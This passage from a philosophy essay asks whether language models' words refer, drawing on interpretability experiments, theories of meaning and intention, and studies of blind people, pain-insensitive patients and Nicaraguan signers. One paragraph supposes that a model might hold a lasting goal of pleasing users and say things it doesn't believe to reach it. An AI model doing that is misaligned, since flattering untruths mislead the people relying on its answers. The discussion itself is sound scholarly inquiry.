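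Williams argues that a match between a system's internal structure and an external one isn't enough for representation, because such matches are easy to find. The system must also exploit the match, which he breaks into two tests. Causal sensitivity means that the relations among the internal states affect what the system does. If slight differences in colour between brain cells happened to match something outside, they would fail this test, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Success relevance means that the system does better because its internal structure matches the external one. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match would not help the frog catch anything.

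Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024). They found that when a model answered questions about capitals, certain layers added a vector that changed its likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed "China" moved the answer towards "Beijing". The intervention often raised the right city's rank without making it the answer, and it had no effect in 37% of cases. Relations between a model's vectors can therefore affect its answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether success depends on a match with the actual capitals or with the words people usually write together.

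Williams proposes a test that uses cases where the facts differ from the patterns in text. Text may link Australia more closely with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more closely with Lagos than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust the activations in one layer to fit either the actual capitals or the word pairings, and see which change improves performance more. They would measure performance by the probability the model assigns to the text if it was trained only on prediction, and by the truth of its answers if it was rewarded for true answers during training.

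Chen and colleagues came close to such a test in *More than Correlation* (2023). They found directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Pushing a city's activations away from its correct coordinates made the models worse at naming its country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams objects that they measured whether answers were true, although the models had only learned to predict text, and that they did not make a similar adjustment for word statistics. He therefore calls it "a live empirical possibility" that text-based models represent the world. Having only text as input and output does not rule out that a model exploits a match with the world, but researchers have yet to show that one does.

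### Rhee's derivative reference

The physicist Joo Yull Rhee thinks these debates rely too much on the picture of one word or state hooking onto one thing. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) starts from the fact that people cannot inspect one another's thoughts. We judge whether someone is referring to Paris in France by seeing if they can distinguish it from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and return to the same city later in the conversation. Rhee uses the term "referential profile" for all the descriptions, memories, feelings, inferences and social practices through which an expression comes to refer to a particular thing.

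A model has no childhood memories of Paris, but Rhee argues that human practice leaves relations in language, which training turns into numerical relations. These are spread across many parts of the network, and the same parts may serve several profiles. On this view, any reference a model has is derivative because it comes from human dealings with the world. Rhee cites findings about features for particular entities and directions related to emotion as indirect evidence for this limited claim.

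The proposal helps researchers decide what to look for. A model might represent the elements of deception, such as the false claim and what each person believes, separately, so failing to find a single internal state for deception would not show that nothing in the model represents it.

Rhee's account explains less well why a state refers to one thing rather than another. A good profile may be evidence that someone refers to Paris, but Luke refers to Peano with hardly any profile. A large set of relations also faces Newman's objection unless something connects it to the world. Rhee relies on the history of human language for that connection, as defenders of inheritance already do.

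### What to look for inside a model

On these theories, D is a better candidate for representing deception if it appears when a liar's messages contain no word for lying, and does not appear for honest mistakes or for sentences that merely deny a deception. Removing D should make the negotiating model pay liars too much, and switching it on should make the model treat honest sellers as untrustworthy. D is a much weaker candidate if it appears whenever the word "deceive" does, or if removing it changes nothing.

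Williams's test could be adapted to deception by using pairs of cases in which the wording is the same but the facts differ. For example, reports may say that a misinformed minister and a swindler each "misled" a committee, though only the swindler knew that his claim was false. Researchers could adjust the model's activations to group speakers either by what they knew or by the words used in the reports, and see which grouping helps the model more in negotiations. If grouping by knowledge helped more, that would be evidence that D concerns more than text.

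Examining a finished model cannot show why D persisted, because two models with identical parameters could have different training histories. Developers would need copies saved at successive stages of training to check whether D grew stronger when rewards began to depend on detecting lies. They could also suppress D in other training runs and check whether the model still improved as much.

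## Whether reference needs a speaker with intentions

Even if such tests showed that D tracks deception, some philosophers would deny that the model's word "deceived" refers to anything, because they think a word refers only if a speaker means something by it. This requirement is separate from experience. A historian can intend to write about Julius Caesar without having met him, and a robot might have cameras and hands but mean nothing by its words.

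Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions and related attitudes, such as beliefs about what words mean. They also argue that models cannot have the right intentions. If both premises are true, a model's sentence about the minister has no meaning.

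### Why a word might need an intention

Ambiguous words give the first premise its clearest support. "The minister lost power on Tuesday night" could be about his office or his electricity. English allows both readings, so something about the occasion has to settle which one the writer said.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the writer's intention settles what the words mean. In their example, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to mean the sports bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, what she said depends partly on what she had in mind, even when her listeners have good reason to understand her differently. Intentions also seem to settle what "tall" means when Sita calls a five-year-old of 130 cm "quite tall". She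 is right if she is comparing him with other children his age, but wrong if she is comparing him with people in general.

These cases show only that a speaker's intention can determine which of a word's existing meanings applies. "Deceived" doesn't have two such meanings, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a more general argument. They point out that the same string of letters could belong to any number of possible languages. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, and they hold that the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. She can't mean just anything, since in Toronto she has no reason to expect anyone to think of a car. On this view, "deceived" refers to deceiving only if the speaker is using it as an English word.

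The general argument is less convincing than the examples, partly because of an exception that Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat was meant, the first speaker's intention fixes what her report means. They think such cases are rare among people. A defender of models could reply that a model is always in Sita's position, though Sita at least intends to pass on what she heard.

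### Whether models lack even implicit intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a speaker can intend to refer to something without consciously planning to. Sita, for example, has one concept for bats, the animals, and another for the bats used in sports. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to refer to the animal.

They give several reasons why a model can't have even this. The program that cuts text into tokens picks out frequent strings of characters, which need not be meaningful units, and it gives "bat" the same number in either sense. Training teaches the model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it had would be about which tokens go together. The same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and they think it has no way of telling that its vectors stand for words. A setting called temperature also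 makes the choice of each token partly random. A model may therefore give inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas Sita, when she hesitates over her words, is choosing between ways of expressing one belief.

The argument about "bat" holds only for the first step of processing. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that each layer of the network updates a token's vector with information from earlier tokens. The vector for "power" can therefore differ between "After the storm the minister lost power" and "After the vote the minister lost power". Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a difference between two vectors doesn't make either of them about electricity. That is true, but it is an objection to the idea that internal states represent things, and facts about tokens don't settle whether they do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also treat later training as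 much the same as prediction, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main argument on the difference between the two.

### Why meaningless answers could still be useful

People learn things from chatbots, which is surprising if the answers mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's explanation is that readers in effect pretend a competent English speaker wrote the answers. When someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a model answers that a bat is a mammal with the ability to fly, the reader takes "bat" to stand for the animal, since otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and plainly false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning", and they think the pretence is worthwhile because it often leads to true beliefs.

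This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why the model's answers are so often true under that interpretation. Trails left by ants would not be true so often. The obvious explanation is that the model was trained on text that people wrote about real bats, and defenders of inheritance say this connection gives the model's word its referent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge a related difficulty. If models assert nothing, their answers are not testimony, and we need to explain how people gain knowledge from them.

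### Design in place of intention

In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch accepts that models have no intentions but thinks their design can serve the same purpose. In Kripke's theory, the intention to keep a name's reference excludes people who give an old name a new use, such as someone who names an aardvark Napoleon. Koch says this matters for people because they are free to continue a practice or abandon it. Developers build a model to apply words as people applied them in its training text, and the model cannot abandon that practice. Koch concludes that the model continues the human use of the words, so they keep their reference.

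Green objects to Koch's claim that models apply words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models learn from the statistical distribution of words, which doesn't seem to be how people learn, and they cannot describe a beach ball in front of them as red. Koch answers that two speakers can use a word in the same way through quite different mechanisms. He adds that a person who couldn't apologise or give warnings could still refer to people by name.

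These replies are good, but a model is less bound to earlier use than Koch suggests. If a user says her aardvark is called Napoleon, the model will use the name that way for the rest of the conversation. Koch could say that the model is continuing the user's practice, and that the user had the necessary intention. But Koch couldn't give this answer if the model introduced the new use itself.

### Sensitivity to grammar

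Green thinks there is an easier way to show that a model's words have their usual meanings. He borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which Green describes as uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka" while treating it as a noun followed by a verb. The words still mean that the dog barks, and the speaker may say something true without knowing what it is. If dust settled in the shape of that sentence, Green would say there were no words on the floor, because grammar did not influence how the dust fell.

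Models have a sophisticated command of syntax, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their output is language. His argument covers words such as "or" and "must" as well as names. It also provides a possible answer to the problem of ambiguity. "Aristotle" in a model's output may refer to the philosopher or to the shipping magnate, and the context will often show which. Where it doesn't, there may be no fact about which man the name refers to, but people are also sometimes ambiguous without realising it, and nobody concludes that their words are meaningless.

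Koch replies that phatic acts need intentions. Austin required a speaker to utter words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, which Koch takes to mean intending them to belong to it. A cough that happens to sound like "go" is not the word "go". Koch also imagines making up and uttering the name "Buguhajorishka", which happens to belong to someone he has never heard of. Even if his grammar were faultless, he would not have referred to that person.

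The cough is a poor counterexample because grammar influences neither coughs nor dust. The made-up name is a better one because it shows that grammar cannot connect a word to its referent. "The minister deceived the committee" has the same grammar as "The minister received the committee" but a different meaning. Green presumably relies on the conventions of English to account for the difference, so he has to explain why those conventions apply to a model's words. The natural explanation is that the model learned them from English text, which brings his view close to Koch's.

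### The designers' intentions

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, attributes the necessary intention to the people who built the model. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them in particular, though nobody at the bank is thinking of either. Wheeler explains this by the purposes that the bank and its customers share. Similarly, a thermostat that correctly displays a temperature of 70.3 degrees displays a truth because its makers designed it to. ChatGPT's designers meant it to answer questions with true sentences, and Wheeler thinks this is enough for its sentences to be true or false.

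Wheeler rejects Koch's claim that reference passes from the training text to the model. In his view, training uses what people wrote only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy. Part of his evidence is ChatGPT's description of its own workings. This is weak support because, according to ChatGPT's output, the description was a summary of public documents. Wheeler still agrees that human text matters. He thinks that if an exact duplicate of a model came about by accident, none of its output would be true, because no one's intentions would lie behind it.

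Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a difficulty for this kind of view. Two teams might build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to run a chatbot. It seems odd that only the second team's model would produce meaningful text. Wheeler could accept this result, since a dial made as a stage prop doesn't indicate a temperature either. But a designer's intention is also very general. It may ensure that "deceived" has its English meaning, but it can't determine whether a minister who "lost power" left office or had no electricity. The bank has account records to tell one Samuel from the other, and a model would need something in the conversation to distinguish the two meanings.

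### A word that nobody used before

Lederman and Mahowald first show how a system without intentions could produce meaningful text. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him because the biographer did, even if the machine made the copy by accident. If a program swaps the name in a sentence for a random one and prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is new and false, but it still has meaning because the name and the structure both come from human text. They think a model's new sentences can inherit their meaning in a similar way, since a model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

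Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that training does not respond to meaning, because the finished model would have been identical if the words in the training text had meant something different but kept the same patterns. But a photocopier would also make identical marks if the words on a page had meant something different, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that ordinary photocopies have meaning. This argument therefore can't show by itself that a model's sentences are meaningless.

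Inheritance is harder to defend when a model coins a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from training text if nobody had called him that before. Lederman and Mahowald think the problem is even clearer if a model draws a new picture from keyboard characters and names its parts, because the parts didn't exist until then.

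Although Lederman and Mahowald discuss only proper names, a newly named form of deception raises the same issue. Suppose a user gives a model the minutes of fifty inquiries and asks it to name any trick that doesn't already have a name. In several of the inquiries, officials started a false rumour about a bridge and then publicly disproved it. The committee concluded that the bridge had been checked thoroughly and never asked about the real fault. The model calls this "drusking". It then finds four more cases and excludes an official who disproved a rumour he had not started. "Drusking" seems to refer to a form of deception, though no earlier speaker used the word for it.

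Defenders of inheritance have a partial answer if the model defines "drusking". Every word in the definition has a history of use, so "drusking" could be short for a phrase that already refers. But somebody has to adopt the word as short for that phrase, and on the standard theory this requires an intention. If the model starts using the word without defining it, as people do with slang, there is no definition for the word to inherit its reference from.

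Lederman and Mahowald argue against the suggestion that the user supplies the intention by agreeing to whatever word the model produces. If a machine feeding random prompts to a model hit on the same request by chance, they judge that the coined name would still refer, though nobody had intended anything by the prompt. They also do not think that training on human ratings explains how the name refers, since they expect that models without such training could also coin names. They find it more promising to say that readers give the word its meaning, but this makes meaning too easy to come by. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, a listener could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not have used an English word.

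There would be no puzzle if the model intended to use "drusking" for that trick, because people introduce words in the same way. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take coined words as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The alternatives are to change the theory of how words get introduced or to deny that the coined words refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the last option, on which a model's familiar words still inherit their referents and only its new words fail to refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably say that readers give "drusking" an ersatz meaning, as they do every other word the model produces. The evidence therefore depends on the judgement that the word refers, which people who deny that models have intentions have reason to doubt.

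### Whether models have beliefs and desires

Lederman and Mahowald connect their argument to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in many situations and makes them easy to work out. Saying that a friend wants coffee helps predict much of what the friend will do, whereas saying that an apple wants to fall adds no new predictions. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may write that Lu reads French and holds office hours. This is much easier to predict by supposing that the model believes what it was told than by calculating with its parameters. Interpretationism doesn't require a system to be conscious to have beliefs, desires and intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald doubt that models are conscious.

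Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They think there is strong evidence that models have internal states that represent the world, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Some of their evidence for such dispositions comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer after playing the other role. Coding agents provide better evidence, since they divide a large task into steps, run tests and change the plan when something fails.

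Goldstein and Levinstein call such behaviour in games "suggestive" but the data "not decisive". The agents they describe take their goals from users and start each session with no memory of the last. Taking goals from users seems a minor problem, because employees also take goals from other people and still form intentions about how to reach them. Instability is more serious, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it potentially the greatest threat. A slight change in a prompt's wording can change a model's behaviour so much that it is hard to see a single goal behind it.

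Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways a language model could have intentions even though its apparent goals and beliefs vary between conversations. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model might have one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. The second explanation could account for almost any inconsistency unless researchers had independent evidence of the goal. Goldstein and Levinstein propose testing whether a model keeps the same strategy in a game when the prompt changes.

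Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think it will be easier to tell whether a model has beliefs in this sense, because researchers can examine its internal states directly. But a state that guides the model under one prompt but not another might not be a belief.

### If models do have intentions

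If models have the right intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is false. A model could meet Kripke's condition for passing on a name, and could introduce "drusking" as a person would. It could also have speaker's reference, which can differ from what its words stand for in English. For example, a model that wrote that an honest minister "deceived" the committee might have meant only that he left it with a false belief, which would be true even though the sentence was false.

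Having some intentions would not be enough for reference, however. Goldstein and Levinstein separate the question of whether models have minds from the question of whether their outputs have meaning. A person who reads French sentences aloud from a phonetic script has beliefs and desires, but that does not settle whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them. Similarly, an agent might intend to win at chess but have no intentions about words.

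To intend "drusking" to stand for a form of deception, a model would need an internal state that was already about deception. So the intention can't be what first connects the model with deception. The same is true of Sita, whose concept has to be about the animal before it can give her word "bat" a referent.

This creates a difficulty for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. If training has given D the function of tracking deception, and D leads the model to write "deceived", then the model seems to have much of what they count as an implicit intention in Sita. They could answer that D is not a concept, because a concept must combine with others to form thoughts, such as the thought that the minister deceived the committee rather than the reverse. Researchers can investigate whether D combines with other states in this way.

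## What people know of things they have never experienced

People, like language models, use words for things they have never experienced. People who have been blind from birth talk about red traffic lights, and people born unable to feel pain warn their children about hot stoves. If a word referred only when its speaker had experienced the referent, a blind woman's remark that the light had turned red would not be about any colour, which is hard to believe. But she could refer to red while knowing few details about it, and she could know many details without knowing what it is like to see it.

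### Mary in the black-and-white room

Frank Jackson introduced the best-known imaginary case in 1982. As he retells it in *Mind and Illusion* (2003), a brilliant scientist called Mary lives in a windowless black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she learns the physical facts about the world, including how eyes and brains respond to colour. When she leaves and sees a red rose, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, though he later gave up the argument. The question about reference is whether Mary's word "red" already referred to red while she was in the room.

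Many philosophers on both sides of Jackson's dispute say Mary makes progress by gaining a phenomenal concept, which people normally can't have without the relevant experience. Ball (2009) argues in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* that no concept depends on experience in this way. He extends Burge's argument about arthritis to colour words. Some people call certain orange things red and accept correction when others object, and nobody doubts that they have the concept of red. Ball thinks Mary can defer to people who have seen colours, as Burge's patient defers to his doctor.

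He gives three reasons to think that Mary's concept of red is the same as that of people who have seen red. First, after leaving the room she could truthfully say, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." For that to be true, she must have wondered about the same thing she now knows, so she already had the concept in the room. Second, while still in the room, she could agree with people who have seen red that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet. If she lacked their concept of red, they would need a second one to share this belief with her, and people don't notice having two. Third, if she gained a new concept on leaving, she would also gain much new knowledge, including that what it is like to see red is not a number, but she obviously knew that already.

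Ball admits that a determined opponent could accept these odd results, but points out that someone could resist Burge's argument about arthritis in the same way.

Ball adds two variations. In one, Mary has never felt pain but picks up a word that a philosopher coined for the pain he is having, and she defers to him about it. In the other, Lonely Mary has no community to defer to. She works out that a certain brain state must go with some experience, and stipulates that "Q" stands for what it is like to be in that state. So on Ball's view, a thinker who knows enough to pick out the experience by description doesn't need to defer to anyone.

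### Possessing a concept and mastering it

Alter, in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, replies that Mary may possess the concept of red in her room without having mastered it. Someone who has merely heard of prime numbers can have beliefs about them, but couldn't work out that there are infinitely many, however well she reasoned. A chemist and a novice may both know that water is H2O, although the novice can't explain what a molecule is. Alter says that Mary masters the concept when she sees the rose, so she better understands what she already knew. He compares her to an ancient Greek philosopher who hears from a reliable source that matter is energy and later learns the physics behind it.

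Ball, in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, doubts that gaining mastery of a concept explains Mary's discovery. The Greek philosopher already knows that matter is energy, so he doesn't discover it when he learns a great deal of physics. Ball also argues that mastery is a mixture of abilities and knowledge. One pianist can improvise but not read music, and another reads music but plays woodenly, so saying that a pianist lacks mastery tells us little. Mastering a concept can likewise involve recognising examples, drawing inferences, knowing how other people use the word and having had certain experiences. Someone who wrongly believes that one is a prime number can still prove that there are infinitely many primes. A person who has heard of elms but never seen one arguably lacks full mastery of "elm", so colours aren't special in this respect.

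This disagreement doesn't threaten Mary's ability to refer to red. Alter accepts only for the sake of argument that she has the concept while in her room, but his account of her progress works if she does. Mastery matters more to how well someone can use a word than to whether they can refer with it. A retired judge might be excellent at telling lies from mistakes in a transcript but hopeless at spotting a liar in a card game, and might never have felt betrayed. So the complaint that a model hasn't mastered "deceive" is uninformative until someone specifies which ability it lacks.

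Ball's argument also relies on the fact that Mary has beliefs, wonders about things and accepts correction. It is disputed whether language models do these things, so his conclusion doesn't automatically apply to them.

### Colour and sight for people born blind

Blind people understand colour and sight much better than Locke supposed. He thought a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be the name of their texture. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in the 1980s that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that colours belong to physical things and that people perceive them only with their eyes. Young blind children also understand that someone can look without seeing. Bedny and colleagues found that blind and sighted adults make the same distinctions between verbs. To both groups, staring is intense and prolonged while peeking is brief, and a flash is bright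 and intermittent while a glow is dim and steady.

Verbs of seeing are closely related to concepts of agency, because what people see affects what they believe. A blind person who knows the difference between looking and seeing can understand how a committee could look at a forged inspection report without seeing that the date was wrong.

Knowledge of how particular things look is patchier. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and used another 35 sighted people online as a reference group. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers measured how closely the two groups' piles matched. They also measured how easily each feature can be put into words, by checking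 how consistently sighted participants used the same few words to describe their piles.

| Feature | Ease of description (higher is easier) | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind people did worst on colour, although it is the easiest to describe and they should have done best on it if they mainly memorised what sighted people told them. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, which works well for shape and badly for colour. The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while almost all the sighted participants said skin. When asked for the odd one out in shape among a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 63% of blind participants chose the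 giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. 55% of blind participants said, correctly, that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of sighted participants, probably because the scales are too fine to see easily.

The results don't entirely rule out Locke's explanation, that blind people do better on shape because they can feel shapes. The researchers also didn't measure how often people talk about the colours of animals.

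A later study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), separated knowing what colours things are from understanding why. It asked blind and sighted people for a common colour of various objects, and how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Blind people agreed with one another about the colours less than sighted people did, but Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, reports no difference between the groups on the second question. Both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs would probably match and that two pairs of trousers might not. Some blind participants explained that polar bears are black to absorb heat, which is wrong about the fur but true of the skin underneath.

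*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated with the average of a sighted reference group at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted participants. In both groups, the estimates closely followed separate ratings of how much having many colours would help the object do its job (0.82 for blind people and 0.84 for sighted people). Blind participants explained, for example, that colours in a fairy-tale book catch a child's attention.

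The researchers assumed, rather than tested, that a blind person's word "white" refers to white when they counted answers as right or wrong. Someone who says that polar bears are black is mistaken only if they use "black" to mean black, and blind people presumably treat such answers as mistakes, as Burge's patient did. The experiments show that blind people also understand a good deal about what these words refer to, though with gaps in detail.

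They also don't show that blind people know what it is like to see red. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018), people who had been blind from early in life judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. So people can learn even this odd association without seeing colours, though seeing them seems to strengthen it. But learning to associate red with weight is far from knowing what red looks like.

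### Pain for people who cannot feel it

The word "pain" is a stronger test, because the feeling seems so essential to it that someone who has never felt pain may seem unable to know what the word is about. People with congenital insensitivity to pain can burn themselves or break a limb without feeling pain. They are in roughly the same position as Ball's version of Mary who has never felt pain, except that they also see other people wince.

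In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues asked a small group of these patients to judge other people's pain. The patients rated verbal descriptions of painful situations similarly to a comparison group. They gave lower and more varied ratings to videos of injuries in which the victim neither showed pain nor cried out. But they recognised pain from facial expressions as well as the comparison group did. Patients with more emotional empathy tended to judge that others were in more pain.

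Danziger's group later scanned the brains of such patients. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, reports that seeing someone else in pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex in both patients and controls, although the patients had never felt pain. These regions are involved in emotional responses, but shared activity there doesn't mean the patients felt pain or knew how it feels.

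The patients' low ratings of the videos illustrate how reference differs from detailed knowledge. Saying that someone underestimates how much a burn hurts assumes that they are judging pain. If the patients' word "pain" referred to wincing and crying out, a low rating for a silent victim would be correct. The errors also suggest that having felt pain helps people judge how painful an injury is when they can see it but have no reaction to go by. The patients had no such trouble with verbal descriptions, which are all that a text-only model gets.

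By analogy with pain, a person who had never felt betrayed could refer to betrayal and recognise that a friend was upset, but might underestimate how much a lie had hurt someone who didn't show it. The gap in their understanding would be narrower than it is for pain, because deception itself has no characteristic feeling.

### Nicaraguan signers and false belief

Research on false belief is most relevant to "deceive", because nobody can follow a deception without keeping track of what the victim wrongly believes. The people in this research had plenty of experience but lacked the words, which is the reverse of the blind participants' situation.

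Until the late 1970s, deaf children in Nicaragua generally grew up apart from one another, using gestures with their hearing families. When new schools brought them together, the children created a sign language, which later pupils learned and developed further. The oldest signers therefore grew up with an early form of the language that had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing.

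Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, followed small groups of older and younger signers over two years. They used picture stories that needed few signs, so as not to test language by accident. In such a story, a boy puts away a toy and leaves, and somebody moves it while he is gone. The participant has to choose the picture that shows where the boy will look when he comes back. Hearing children usually pass such tests at around four or five. The older signers, who were adults, generally did badly, and they used few signs for mental states when describing people's behaviour. The younger signers did better on both. By the end of the study, the older signers whose language for mental states had grown had also become better at understanding false beliefs.

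The adults who failed had spent more than twenty years among people who lost things, got things wrong and sometimes lied. They had presumably been fooled themselves. If experiencing examples of false belief were enough to acquire the concept, they should have acquired it long before. Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning language contributes something that social experience alone does not.

One possible reason, which the psychologist Jill de Villiers has defended in work on children, is that language lets people put a falsehood inside a true sentence. "He thinks the toy is under the bed" can be true when the toy is in the cupboard. There is no toy under the bed to see, but the sentence states what the boy believes and makes it easier to predict where he will look. Written sentences can do this just as well as spoken ones.

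The study is small, and nobody assigned the signers to different kinds of language. Those who learned more mental-state signs probably also had more conversations, which could have helped in other ways. Failing the picture task also doesn't prove that someone has no concept of belief. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) reported that 15-month-old infants looked longer, as if surprised, when an actor searched in a place that didn't fit her false belief. Attempts to replicate such findings have had mixed results. A safer conclusion is that language for mental states helps people use the idea of false belief to predict what someone will do.

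Under Alter's distinction, an older signer who had just learned the sign for "think" from a younger one could already refer to thinking by deference. Learning to predict where the boy would look took longer and was part of mastering the concept. On this reading, the study provides little evidence about what reference requires, but good evidence that language helps people master one of the concepts that make up deception.

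### Other senses, bodies and social lives

Trott warns that studies of blind people's visual knowledge don't make blind people comparable to language models. The studies concern whether understanding visual words requires vision. Their participants could draw on the rest of their human experience, including touch, hearing, smell, a body, a family and a history of conversations with people in the same room, all of which a text-only model lacks.

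The objection defeats any quick argument from blind people to models. Harnad can easily explain why a blind woman's "red" refers. She can think of red as the property of ripe tomatoes that sighted people detect with their eyes, and she has handled tomatoes and touched her own eyes. For her, "red", like "zebra", gets its referent through other words she learned from experience. The studies refute the cruder view that every word needs its own experience, but not the claim that some words do. The argument against that claim has to come from elsewhere, such as Chalmers's imagined thinkers without senses.

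This objection is weaker for colour, which has no equivalent in touch or hearing. As Hauptman and colleagues point out, blind people's knowledge of colour must therefore come largely from language and from what they infer with its help. The researchers also asked their questions of a text-only version of GPT-4, released in 2023, which had no senses. Its estimates correlated with those of individual blind and sighted participants at about 0.5, somewhat below the agreement between people. It also gave more colours to the objects whose colours serve a purpose. Its explanation for the instruction manual began "Most I've seen", though it had never seen one. The results suggest that a learner can get a fair amount of detailed knowledge about colour without any senses, but they don't show that the model reached its answers as people do.

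The objection is more convincing for pain. People who cannot feel pain still feel fear, grief and disgust, and they can be distressed by seeing an injury, according to *Pain suffering and the self*. They can think of pain as another unpleasant state, and the link between empathy and pain ratings in Danziger's patients suggests that such feelings help them do so. There is no good evidence that a text-only model has feelings to use this way.

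Deception is a different case. The older Nicaraguan signers had working eyes, healthy bodies and long social lives, all of which the objection says a model lacks. These had not been enough for them to follow a false belief reliably, but they may still have been necessary. The signers learned their new signs face to face, from people who could point to what was happening around them, and they already had desires and beliefs. A text-only model is trained on an enormous amount of language about belief without any of this. No human has been in that position, so studies of people can't show how much of the concept language alone would supply.

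## How much text alone teaches about the senses and about agents

Text-only models learn from language alone, which no human has done, so researchers can use them to measure how much of a concept language supplies by itself. They usually do this by comparing a model's answers with people's. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if nobody can measure a difference between what a text-only system and a system with senses learn about a concept, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for the question at hand. But these comparisons measure knowledge. Luke knew almost nothing about Peano and still referred to him, so a poor score doesn't show that a model's word has no referent.

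### Directions and colours from a few examples

A text model might learn how the words in a group relate to one another without connecting any of them to the world. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples could then connect the whole group to the world. They wrote small grids of zeros with a single 1, whose position stood for a direction. A 1 in the top right corner stood for "northeast". The prompt showed labelled grids for some directions, such as north and east, and the model had to label a grid for a direction not among them, such as southwest.

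The researchers represented each colour by the three numbers computers use for amounts of red, green and blue light, so red is (255, 0, 0). The prompt named six basic colours and 57 others from one region of the colour range, and the model had to name colours from outside that region.

A model might pass such a test from memory, because many web pages list colour codes next to colour names. Patel and Pavlick therefore repeated the test in rotated worlds. A rotated world turns all the directions or colours by the same angle, which makes the labels wrong but keeps the relations between them. For example, someone who is pointed east and told that it is north can work out that west is south. A random world shuffles the labels, which destroys the relations. A model that uses the relations should do about as well in a rotated world as in the true one, and worse in a random one.

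GPT-3, a text-only model with 175 billion parameters, showed this pattern. The table gives the percentage of its first answers that were correct for concepts missing from the prompt.

| Concepts | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms such as "left" | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

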